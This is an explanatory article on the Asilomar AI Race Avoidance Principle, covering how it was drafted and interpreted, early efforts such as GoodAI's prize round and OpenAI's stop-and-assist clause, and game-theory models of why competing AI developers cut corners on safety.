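# The Asilomar Race Avoidance Principle and What Commercial AI Competition Did to It

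## What does the Race Avoidance Principle ask, and of whom?

The Race Avoidance Principle is the fifth of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for artificial intelligence that came out of a conference in California in January 2017. It reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The worry behind it is that companies competing to be first with a product each have a reason to shorten testing. Under the principle, they should deal with that problem together.

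### The conference and the vote

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, organised the conference. It had held its first conference on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015. The second ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, straight after a workshop for researchers the Institute funded. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names roughly 150 participants, including people from several competing AI developers. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg from DeepMind, Yann LeCun from Facebook, Andrew Ng from Baidu and Eric Schmidt from Google. Elon Musk sat on a panel and helped pay for the event. Amodei and another participant, Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI.

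According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began drafting the principles well before the conference. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled the many views they found on how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps to turn into principles. They then surveyed the invitees and heavily revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups went through the text, added new principles, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for every version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

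A bar that high probably favours broad wording, since a precise duty gives people more to object to. The technology site Gizmodo reported that the debates were often contentious. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the local organisers, told the site he hoped people would interpret the first principle, on "beneficial intelligence", in many ways. The Institute likewise described the whole list as "certainly open to differing interpretations", according to Grebey's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*.

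After the conference, the Future of Life Institute opened the list of principles for signature. More than 1,500 people had signed by 31 January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017). The counter on the Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now shows 5,720. The Institute sorts signers into AI and robotics researchers and "others", with no separate category for companies, and a researcher's signature did not commit their employer to anything.

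The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described the list of principles as "material for vigorous discussion" and as "aspirational goals". Gizmodo noted at the time that the list had no means of enforcement, no procedure for updating it and no call for government oversight. In an interview with the Institute for *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene defended the decision not to make the principles legally binding. He said the task at that stage was to establish norms and institutions "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise".

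### The sentence, word by word

The principle places the duty on "teams developing AI systems", not on governments, investors or customers. Principle 3, by contrast, mentions public officials, calling for exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers. A team is also smaller than a company, and a research team may want three more weeks of testing but have no say over the launch date. Read literally, then, the principle addresses some people who lack the power to follow it. It makes practical sense only if "teams" includes the firms that employ them. The firms that matter most are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

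Critics see the absence of governments as a fault in the whole exercise. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that an invitation-only meeting of experts and executives let the people who develop a technology set the terms on which the public and regulators would later discuss it. The omission also creates a practical problem for Principle 5, which names nobody else to step in if cooperation between teams fails.

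*Should.* Principles 21 and 22, on catastrophic risks and on self-improving systems, use "must". Principle 5 uses the weaker verb.

"Actively cooperate" is the most demanding part of the sentence. Principle 6, that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working life, already covers a developer's own conduct. A company could test every model thoroughly, never speak to a competitor, and satisfy Principle 6 in full, but it would still fall short of Principle 5, which calls for companies to cooperate with each other.

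On a milder reading, a developer cooperates by being careful in its own work, much as a driver cooperates with other drivers by staying in lane. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark wrote that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions". This reading is sensible, since precautions are what everyone ultimately wants from the others. But it gives the word "actively" little meaning, and Askell, Brundage and Clark also recommended joint research, more openness and common standards, all of which need contact between firms.

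A developer *cuts corners* when it does less testing, safeguarding or disclosure than its own standard or an accepted one calls for, in order to save time or money. Askell, Brundage and Clark described a hypothetical company that has built an image-recognition model that performs very well. Its engineers have not yet evaluated the model properly under real-world conditions, and the company knows that its tests don't cover everything the model can do. Nobody at the company wants an unsafe product, but it fears that a competitor will reach the market first, so it releases the model anyway and gambles that its limited in-house testing will be enough. The quick release conflicts with the principle only because the company skipped tests to achieve it.

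There were hardly any AI safety standards in January 2017. Gizmodo observed that AI research, unlike many other technology sectors, was not bound by formal safety regulations or standards. The main international committee for AI standards, a joint body of the standards organisations ISO and IEC, was proposed to its parent bodies in November 2017 and first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). A year later, *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) still described standardisation efforts as "only beginning". ISO's work dealt mainly with market efficiency, and that of the engineers' association IEEE with ethical concerns. Leading AI laboratories that worried about the risks of development were "conspicuously absent" from these efforts. Cihon also cited a 2017 survey by Seth Baum as evidence that laboratories pursuing advanced AI varied widely in their safety procedures.

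The principle does not define "safety standards." If the term means accepted, written standards, a developer in 2017 had almost none to violate. If it means each developer's own standards, the company that promises least is the least likely to break its word. The principle can constrain conduct only if the teams first agree on standards and write them, a task it does not mention.

The principle does not require anyone to slow down, though complying might have that effect because testing takes time. The title, "Race Avoidance", suggests that the race itself should be avoided, but the text is directed at only one of its effects. Two companies could compete as hard as they liked and still comply, provided that both kept up their safety work. The preamble to the list supports this reading, since it anticipates the "continued development" of AI.

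The omission is more noticeable because Asilomar is famous in science for a meeting in February 1975, when about 140 participants, most of them molecular biologists, worked out safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Blue and Hogan recount that a committee of scientists had called for a moratorium on the research the year before, and that the 1975 meeting set the conditions for lifting it. The biologists had paused their work before writing the rules, whereas the AI conference wrote its principles without pausing any research. When the Institute did call for a six-month pause, in March 2023, its open letter quoted Principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with care, rather than Principle 5, which offered little support for a pause.

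### Two neighbouring principles

Principle 4, Research Culture, comes just before Race Avoidance, which is Principle 5, and calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers. It is broader and less specific than Race Avoidance. Conn pointed out that it does not distinguish cooperation on safety from cooperation on AI development itself. Two laboratories that shared their best ideas for making models more powerful would fit Principle 4 well but might do nothing for Race Avoidance, and could even set back its purpose if those ideas advanced faster than the safety work. Race Avoidance states what the cooperation is for, so an observer can check whether it serves that purpose.

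Principle 18 has the more misleading title, "AI Arms Race". It reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack people without a human decision, and the parties to such a race are mainly states and their armed forces. A footnote in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) distinguishes Principle 18, which concerns these weapons, from Race Avoidance, which concerns companies racing to create AI technology. Neither principle covers states that compete to lead the world in AI for economic or political advantage, because they are not building autonomous weapons and are not "teams developing AI systems".

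Even participants conflated the three principles. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), the Institute asked the philosopher Patrick Lin about Principle 5. He replied that he would "lump race avoidance into the research culture", and then talked about how to avoid an arms race.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, complained that Principle 18 had no "operational form". A race takes at least two, he said, so each side can insist that it is not racing and that the trouble would end if the other relaxed. This objection applies only partly to Principle 5, which gives each team something to do. A company can offer to share test results or attend a standards meeting whatever its rivals say, and outsiders can see whether it did. But a company can still make the excuse that it was willing to cooperate and found no partner.

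### Hockey helmets and the race to the bottom

The usual explanation for why careful companies need to cooperate is that they face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an everyday example in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973). Most professional ice hockey players at the time played bareheaded, although they knew the danger. One told *Newsweek* that it was foolish to go without a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. In secret ballots, players almost always favoured such a rule, according to a column on Schelling's work (Taipei Times, 2005).

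EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, a teaching page on game theory, sets out the logic for two teams. Playing without helmets helps a team slightly, because its players see and hear better, overheat less and look more intimidating. Each team cares more about winning than about the added safety, so its first choice is that only the other team wears helmets, and its last is that it alone wears them. Both teams would rather that everyone wore helmets than that no one did, since the odds of winning are the same either way and helmets prevent injuries. But whatever the other team does, a team improves its chances by taking its helmets off. Both teams therefore do so, and end up with their third choice when they could have had their second. The National Hockey League required helmets for new players from the 1979–80 season, and the last player without one retired after the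 1996–97 season.

The helmet example fits AI companies fairly well, with safety testing in place of helmets. Each company would rather everyone tested thoroughly than nobody did, but each fears being the only one to delay a release for testing.

In such a situation, competitors can enter a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its safety effort over time because the others do or may. Suppose one developer cuts its testing from eight weeks to six. A rival, afraid of losing customers, cuts to five, and the first developer then cuts to four in response, not because it considers four weeks sensible. Suspicion alone can start such a race. Askell, Brundage and Clark described spirals of this kind, in which one party loses trust and stops cooperating, and others follow. They added that growing trust can also draw more parties into cooperation.

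The AI case is harder than the hockey one in several ways. Everyone in the arena can see who is wearing a helmet. Schelling noted that enforcement depends on whether people can observe one another's choices, and contrasted snow tyres, which anyone can see on a parked car, with vaccination, which is invisible unless people roll up their sleeves. Safety testing inside a company is closer to vaccination. A player without a helmet also mostly risks injury to himself, while a badly tested AI system can harm people who had no part in the decision. Finally, hockey had a league that could impose a helmet rule, whereas Principle 5 leaves AI developers to arrange cooperation among themselves.

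### Three forms of cooperation

"Actively cooperate" can mean several kinds of conduct, and a company may be good at one and refuse another. Rivals can adopt *shared standards*, which hold them to the same minimum of safety work. They can practice *information sharing* by telling each other about dangers, flaws and safety methods. They can also set a *joint limit on pace* by agreeing how fast, or how far, to advance the capabilities of their systems.

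| Form of cooperation | What would keep the principle | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Rivals agree on a minimum of testing and safeguards, and each meets it even when a competitor is about to launch first | A developer skips agreed tests to win a launch date, or refuses to help set any common minimum |
| Information sharing | A developer warns rivals of a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard, and passes on methods that work | A developer keeps quiet about a danger that rivals' systems probably share, in order to stay ahead |
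| Joint limit on pace | Rivals hold back a training run or a release together until the safety work has caught up | Refusal alone breaks nothing; pressing on after safety work has fallen behind does |

Shared standards are the closest to the principle's text and also the easiest to fake. Rivals could agree on a very low minimum, meet it every time, and cut no corners by that standard. A fair test therefore has to cover how strict the standard is as well as whether rivals meet it. Some standards are more or less self-enforcing, such as the one for USB connectors, an example given by Askell, Brundage and Clark. A manufacturer that departs from it makes a plug that fits almost nothing. Safety testing has no such built-in penalty, because a customer can use a poorly tested model with the same software as a well tested one.

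The word "actively" implies that teams should share information, and the nuclear power industry shows how sharing can support common standards. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, American operators set up and paid for a private regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and circulates the results within the industry. Sharing is harder for AI companies because a report on a model's dangers can also reveal how the model works. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, asked early on how teams could give each other feedback without giving up trade secrets. Companies can keep design secrets as part of ordinary competition, but they breach the principle when they keep secret a hazard that others need to know about.

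Principle 5 does not call for a joint limit on pace. A developer that refuses such a limit but keeps its safety work at full strength has not broken the principle, though refusing may be unwise for other reasons. But a developer may find that it cannot do the tests its standard requires at the speed its rivals are setting. It can then cut the tests, fall behind alone, or ask the others to slow down with it. Only the last of these is cooperation to avoid corner-cutting, so in a fast enough race the principle can still lead a developer to ask for a slower pace.

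## How was the principle understood in its first years?

People who discussed the Race Avoidance Principle in 2017 and 2018 generally agreed with it but were less sure that anyone could get companies to follow it. Some hoped a better research culture would lead companies to do so, and others hoped commercial self-interest would. A Czech company offered prize money for ideas, and OpenAI published a promise to drop out of the race under certain conditions.

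### The 2017 interviews

The Future of Life Institute published articles on individual principles during 2017, and Conn's article on Race Avoidance appeared on 4 August. Conn quoted Elon Musk, who had recently said that AI companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor that races will crush one that does not. Conn accepted that companies cannot survive without competing, and therefore asked whether rivals could cooperate on safety while competing on everything else.

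Susan Craw, a professor of AI at Robert Gordon University in Scotland, thought the principle would be "quite difficult to police" unless people simply accepted it. She said much would depend on who else was in the field. In Conn's companion article on Principle 4, Craw had suggested that a cooperative culture might work better in universities, where competitive advantage matters less than in industry.

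The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. Secrecy makes policing even harder because rivals cannot see one another's tests. Schneider was also one of the few people in the two articles to mention an outside enforcer: she thought regulatory agencies might help, at least within one country, with those who resisted a norm of cooperation and transparency.

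Patrick Lin wanted a common culture first, but he thought there was no AI community to have one, because programmers, roboticists and data scientists came from separate fields and had no shared identity. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was much more optimistic when he spoke to Conn. He pointed to joint projects between universities, companies and non-profits, to bloggers who called out bad practice, and to industry laboratories that increasingly published their research. Skilled researchers were also scarce, so they could make demands of their employers about openness and the choice of projects as well as salary.

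Avin's last point is relevant to the worry that a team may have no say over a launch date. Researchers who can easily find another job do have some say. But they keep that influence only while they are hard to replace, and they will use it for safety only if they care enough to risk a dispute.

Joshua Greene treated corner-cutting as a moral failing. He said a company that skimps on safety puts its private good above the public good, and has a reason to do so only if it expects a disproportionate share of the benefits. This account fits the company in Musk's remark less well, because that company races out of fear of being crushed rather than hope of winning. Greene could reply that survival is also a private good, but the two kinds of company need different remedies. An appeal to conscience might restrain a greedy company, while a frightened one needs some assurance that its competitors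 will hold back too.

John Havens, who directed an initiative on AI ethics at IEEE, argued that safety is good for business. He wanted developers to treat safety as more than preventing physical harm, and to ask how a system handles people's personal data and whether it fits their values. He said that asking these questions gives developers a chance to make a better product and earns them trust. If this were always true, companies would do all the necessary safety work for profit and nobody would need Principle 5. It probably holds for faults that customers notice, but it holds much less well for rare, severe failures or for harm to people who never bought the product.

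Havens also told Conn that he loved the sentiment of Principle 4, but that the next sentence should give him a next step. His complaint applies equally to the Race Avoidance Principle.

### GoodAI's workshops and prize round

GoodAI, a company in Prague, tried to find next steps. The video-game developer Marek Rosa had started it in 2014 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a broad range of intellectual tasks. On 29 May 2017, the AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI had founded, held a workshop there for six people. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017) reports that they discussed how to keep research on general AI from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy powerful systems sooner.

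The group worked with roadmaps, diagrams of how events might unfold. One covered the years before anyone has AGI and listed the main actors, actions and risk factors at each stage. Another, which GoodAI had drawn before the workshop, started with an imaginary company, C1, that had just built the first AGI. It showed the choices C1 and others could make and marked the outcomes in traffic-light colours. The participants spent most of their time on the period before AGI because they wanted to prevent a race, and dealing with it afterwards might be too late.

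When they worked through the dilemmas of different actors, they often found that cooperation would spread safety measures and make the race less intense. They proposed starting with matters of little commercial value, such as training talent together, so that rivals could build trust before they had much to lose. Their most concrete idea was an "AI safety helpline" that would give any developer free and anonymous advice. A company could use it without revealing what it was working on, which partly answers the worry about trade secrets. However, because callers would be anonymous, the helpline's operators could not warn anyone about a careless developer.

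Afanasjeva and colleagues also saw risks in cooperation. If developers kept announcing that AGI was close and it failed to arrive, their partners might stop believing them. Some forms of cooperation that seem sensible might also make development less safe, a possibility the group left for further study.

A second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, brought together 14 people, mostly from universities, research institutes and Japanese technology companies. The participant list includes nobody from OpenAI, DeepMind or Google. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, reporting for GoodAI, described doubts about whether avoiding a race was desirable, since competition can focus effort and bring out the best solutions. It might be wiser, on this view, to manage the race. GoodAI decided to drop "Race Avoidance" from the name of its planned prize round. This brought the project closer to the text of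 Principle 5, which contains no objection to competition as such.

The Tokyo report also differs from Greene on motives. Rosa and colleagues wrote that a race can develop regardless of the competitors' motives, and that an organisation may hurry because it hopes to help humanity. Such an organisation can feel justified in cutting corners because it sees every month of delay as a month of lost benefits.

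Many of the questions that GoodAI collected for the prize round concerned enforcement:

- What would make the winner of a race keep to agreements it had signed earlier?
- Why would a company enter an alliance, and why would it stay?
- How could the others be safe if unknown developers refused to cooperate?
- How much transparency is best, and how can a developer demonstrate it?

One partial answer from the participants was a thought experiment in which every developer assumes that it will not be first to build transformative AI, or will have no part in building it. Developers who reasoned this way would probably choose rules that protect everybody. The report also argued that coming second has to be acceptable, because a competitor that expects to lose everything has little reason to be patient. Rosa and colleagues worried, however, about overregulation and about alarmist media coverage that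 might provoke it. They listed regulation, self-regulation and structured incentives as options to discuss, but did not choose among them.

They may have felt that there was time. Their working assumption was that companies in 2017 were competing over gradual improvements in narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks), and that a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race for AGI might begin in about 15 years, around 2032.

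The prize round, now called Solving the AI Race, opened on 18 January 2018 and closed on 18 May. Entrants proposed solutions to two problems. Developers might neglect safety procedures or agreements to move faster, and only a few people might benefit from the technology. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, 194 people or teams from 41 countries registered and 59 entries came in. Judges scored each shortlisted entry from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, ethical integrity, novelty and acceptance. Acceptance meant how likely the actors involved were to agree to the idea. In the original plan, industry leaders were to judge the ten best entries separately and award their own prize. The final rules kept a single panel and made acceptance one of the five criteria.

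Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, announced the results on 18 July. Three entries won $3,000 each and three runners-up won $2,000 each, a total of $15,000 from a challenge with a $5 million fund. Among the top entries, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified global solutions to AI safety, and Ehrik Aldana offered a theory of how states might coordinate. Among the runners-up, Gordon Worley proposed self-regulation, while Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers. These two proposals are the closest to Principle 5 because both would organise the developers themselves. A guild could also give engineers a collective voice independent of their employers.

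The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. GoodAI mainly wanted a wide range of ideas at this stage, and the round did well by that measure. GoodAI expected a later round to focus on measurable targets and on whether proposals would hold up under pressure.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, made the boldest promise of the period in its Charter. It published the Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). Echoing Principle 5, OpenAI promised to "actively cooperate" with other research and policy institutions. In what readers now call the stop-and-assist clause, it wrote that it feared a competitive race late in the development of AGI, with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI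 before OpenAI did.

The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details of any assistance to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The reasoning behind the clause is that if one of two careful laboratories close to building AGI withdraws and lends its staff and computers to the other, the leader has less reason to hurry and more people to do the safety work. Of the three forms of cooperation, this comes closest to a joint limit on pace, but only one side has promised anything, and the leader can still go as fast as it likes.

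The Charter does not say what makes a project value-aligned or who decides. This leaves the important judgements to OpenAI, which has an obvious motive to find fault with a rival it would have to help. To apply the clause, OpenAI would also need to estimate a competitor's chances from outside, while that competitor had good reason to hide its progress. If the leading project were reckless, the clause would impose no duty and OpenAI would presumably keep racing, even though the pressure to cut corners is greatest in that case. Several developers addressed this case years later in their safety frameworks. The clause also does not help when two projects are level or when OpenAI is ahead.

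But OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would give it too little influence. The argument is reasonable, but it commits the company to competing hard until it stops, and by then it may have investors who funded it to win.

Investors soon became a problem. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an account of the negotiations over Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, announced in July 2019. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied it existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

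The passage appears to come from an investigation of Altman by *The New Yorker*. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), that investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Amodei. Amodei now leads a competitor, so he has an interest in how the story is told. A merger is only one way to assist another project, so the provision would not have cancelled the clause. But it gave a commercial partner a veto over the most complete form of assistance, barely a year after OpenAI had made the promise.

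The clause came up again in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before they agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, says the attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter. It counts this among the gains and quotes a Delaware official who called it "one of the key concessions that we got".

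The wording in California is weaker. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The company can do that by leaving the existing web page up. *Not For Private Gain* acknowledged that the stop-and-assist clause would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

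On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new list of five principles. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not mention stopping to help a rival, but he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In one respect this is closer to a joint limit on pace than the Charter's clause, since it allows for several developers to hold back together. But Altman only predicted this collaboration and did not say what would trigger it, whereas the Charter made a commitment.

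Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This slightly overstates the change, because OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, and the clause promising to step aside was still on its website in June. That month, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. The company then had two statements of principle in force, and only the older one contained the promise.

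In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for any information on how OpenAI would put the clause into practice. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) called on the company to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm that it still stood by the commitment and to describe how it had prepared. A commitment that needs confirming after eight years is unlikely to reassure a rival deciding how long to spend on tests.

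### The Partnership on AI and California

In 2017, people who wanted a permanent forum for cooperation usually looked to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had set up the year before. Martina Kunz, a researcher at the Cambridge centre where Avin worked, pointed Conn to its goals, which included developing and sharing best practices and providing an open platform for discussion. Conn saw the Partnership as a sign that companies recognised the dangers of a race and wanted to address them.

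Best practices could in time become shared standards, and a regular meeting place makes it easier to share information. But neither of the goals that Kunz mentioned covered a joint limit on pace, and neither gave the Partnership the power to inspect a member's testing or punish a member for skipping it.

Public authorities approved of the principles but did little more. California's legislature endorsed all 23 in a 2018 resolution, and a 2023 resolution reprinted all of them, including Race Avoidance. Such resolutions express the legislature's opinion but create no legal duty, and no state agency was responsible for checking whether developers cooperated.

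Conn's August article ended with open questions, including how to help teams monitor their own work and keep proper safety procedures in place. No one Conn interviewed about Race Avoidance proposed penalizing companies that ignored it.

Conn also noted that the Partnership's members were mainly Western, while companies elsewhere, especially in China, were trying to catch up with American and European companies and perhaps overtake them. If only Western companies followed a standard, each of them could cite foreign competition as an excuse to drop it. But the founding members were also competing with one another, and even if more companies had joined, Google would still not have known whether Facebook had finished its tests.

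## Why do rivals cut corners, and when can they cooperate?

Since at least 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of how competition leads developers who want safe systems to cut corners. The models simplify companies drastically, but they show what pushes careful competitors towards risk. Their implications for some forms of cooperation conflict, mostly because they rest on different assumptions.

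### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set up a model that many later researchers have built on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities describe the race:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. It can take any value from 0 to a maximum, µ, and all values are equally likely.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
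- A team's score is c − s, so precautions cost speed. The team with the highest score wins.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. Its own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e.

Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

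Suppose two teams know each other's capability, which is 0.9 for team A and 0.6 for team B. Enmity is 1, so each team thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.1. B could beat that by setting its own safety just below 0.5, which would give it an almost even chance of winning without a disaster, whereas losing would give it nothing. A foresees this and lowers its safety to 0.3, where its score is 0.6 and B could match it only by taking no precautions at all, which would make a disaster certain. A wins, and the probability of a disaster is 70%. Without a rival, A would have chosen complete safety.

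If A's safety level is s and its lead in capability is Δ (here 0.3), B has to cut its own safety to s − Δ to overtake A. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to B, and losing would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between them. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so in general this is the highest safety level A can choose without giving B a reason to overtake it. If the lead is larger than the enmity, A can choose complete safety. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, A's safety level doubles to 0.6 and the risk drops to 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1 while enmity stays at 1, the risk rises to 90%.

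The example fits Musk's picture of the race better than Greene's. Team A is already stronger and lowers its precautions only because it fears being overtaken. But this fear depends on how much A minds losing. If enmity were zero, both teams would take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over all possible team capabilities. The table gives the results of their formulas when µ is 1.

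| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

A third team increases the risk in every case here. When all capabilities are public, this happens because the top team usually has a smaller lead with three teams than with two, averaging a quarter of µ instead of a third. However, extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking (a high µ), because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

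Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Each team then has to reason from averages. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes its own victory more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, where n is the number of teams and 1/n is its chance of winning anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at s = µ/(en). A team that knows a strong rival is just behind it has a much stronger reason to cut its safety further.

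The dangerous knowledge in the model is about who is ahead. Developers can still share other information, which is one of the three forms of cooperation that the Race Avoidance Principle might involve. They can warn each other about hazards and pass on safety methods without revealing who is ahead, although a detailed warning may partly reveal it.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to examine another method, in which developers promise in advance to donate much of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. Losers then get something they value from the winner's success. Suppose teams A and B both pledge half the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Their effective enmity falls from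 1 to 0.625, and the risk in the example falls from 70% to 52%. Bova and colleagues found that developers benefit most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous. However, developers would want every competitor to sign, and a winner with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings to enforce its promise.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treated the race to the bottom as a choice each developer makes between being careful and cutting corners, without knowing what the other will do. They identified five factors that make a careful choice more likely. Most of the examples in the table are adapted from points in their paper.

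| Factor | What it means | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer is more confident that the others will be careful | A developer opens its test records to outsiders, so rivals can see that it did the tests |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains more if all are careful | Customers pay more for AI systems once the whole industry tests them properly |
| Low exposure | A developer loses less if it alone is careful | Customers can switch easily, so a developer that launches two months late can win them back |
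| Low advantage | A developer gains less by cutting corners while others are careful | Courts make a developer pay for the harm that an untested system causes |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses more if all cut corners | Developers expect a serious accident to bring burdensome regulation on all of them |

Some invented numbers show how the factors work together. Suppose a developer gets a payoff of 3 if both it and its rival are careful, and 1 if both cut corners. If only one of them cuts corners, that one gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival will be careful. Being careful is then worth 3p on average, and cutting corners is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Cutting corners is therefore always better by 1, even if the developer is certain that its rival will be careful.

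Suppose a liability law reduces the reward for cutting corners against a careful rival from 4 to 2. Cutting corners is then worth p + 1, and being careful is better whenever p is above one half. Any of the other factors can lower this threshold. For instance, if the value of mutual care rises from 3 to 4, being careful is better whenever the developer thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to be careful.

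In 2017, Patrick Lin wanted AI researchers to develop a common culture first, which would mainly raise trust. But trust doesn't help while a developer does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so the rewards have to change too. Trust and rewards can also reinforce each other. Askell and colleagues point out that a developer with less to gain from cheating is easier to trust.

Drug companies, like AI companies, profit from being early, but they do not race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have set a minimum safety standard that most people find acceptable. AI companies faced few such constraints in 2019.

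Askell and colleagues acknowledged limits to their analysis. Companies can be careful to different degrees, and may neglect safety without deciding to. An agreement may be so vague that nobody can say who broke it. The argument also assumes that being first is an advantage. In many industries later entrants do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes, which gives companies in those industries less reason to hurry.

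### When safety rules help or do harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to study which habits spread through an industry when developers tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move. In the model, a careful developer pays for safety work and advances at speed 1. A careless one saves that cost and moves faster, say at speed 1.5, but a setback may wipe out everything it has gained.

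When the final prize is close, the results depend on how likely that setback is:

- Above 78%, carelessness ruins too many developers, and careful behaviour spreads without any rules.
- Between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off if all were careful, but careless behaviour spreads. Safety rules help here.
- Below 33%, careless developers do better as individuals and as a group. Rules that slow them down reduce the average gain.

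If everyone is careless, they all reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, which makes up for the setbacks as long as these happen less than a third of the time. Above that rate, carelessness is bad for the group, but it remains attractive to individuals until setbacks are much more frequent, because a careless developer who faces a careful one wins the whole prize instead of sharing it. With more than two teams, this middle range grows and the range in which developers are careful of their own accord disappears.

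When the prize is far off, the income from each step on the way matters more than winning. Careful behaviour then spreads more easily, and Han and colleagues found that in some cases a little more risk-taking would raise the average gain.

Their finding that rules can do harm depends on averaging gains over the competitors only. The setback hits the careless developer or, in some versions of the model, all the competitors. Counting any harm to the public would lower the 33% boundary and leave fewer cases in which carelessness is best for all.

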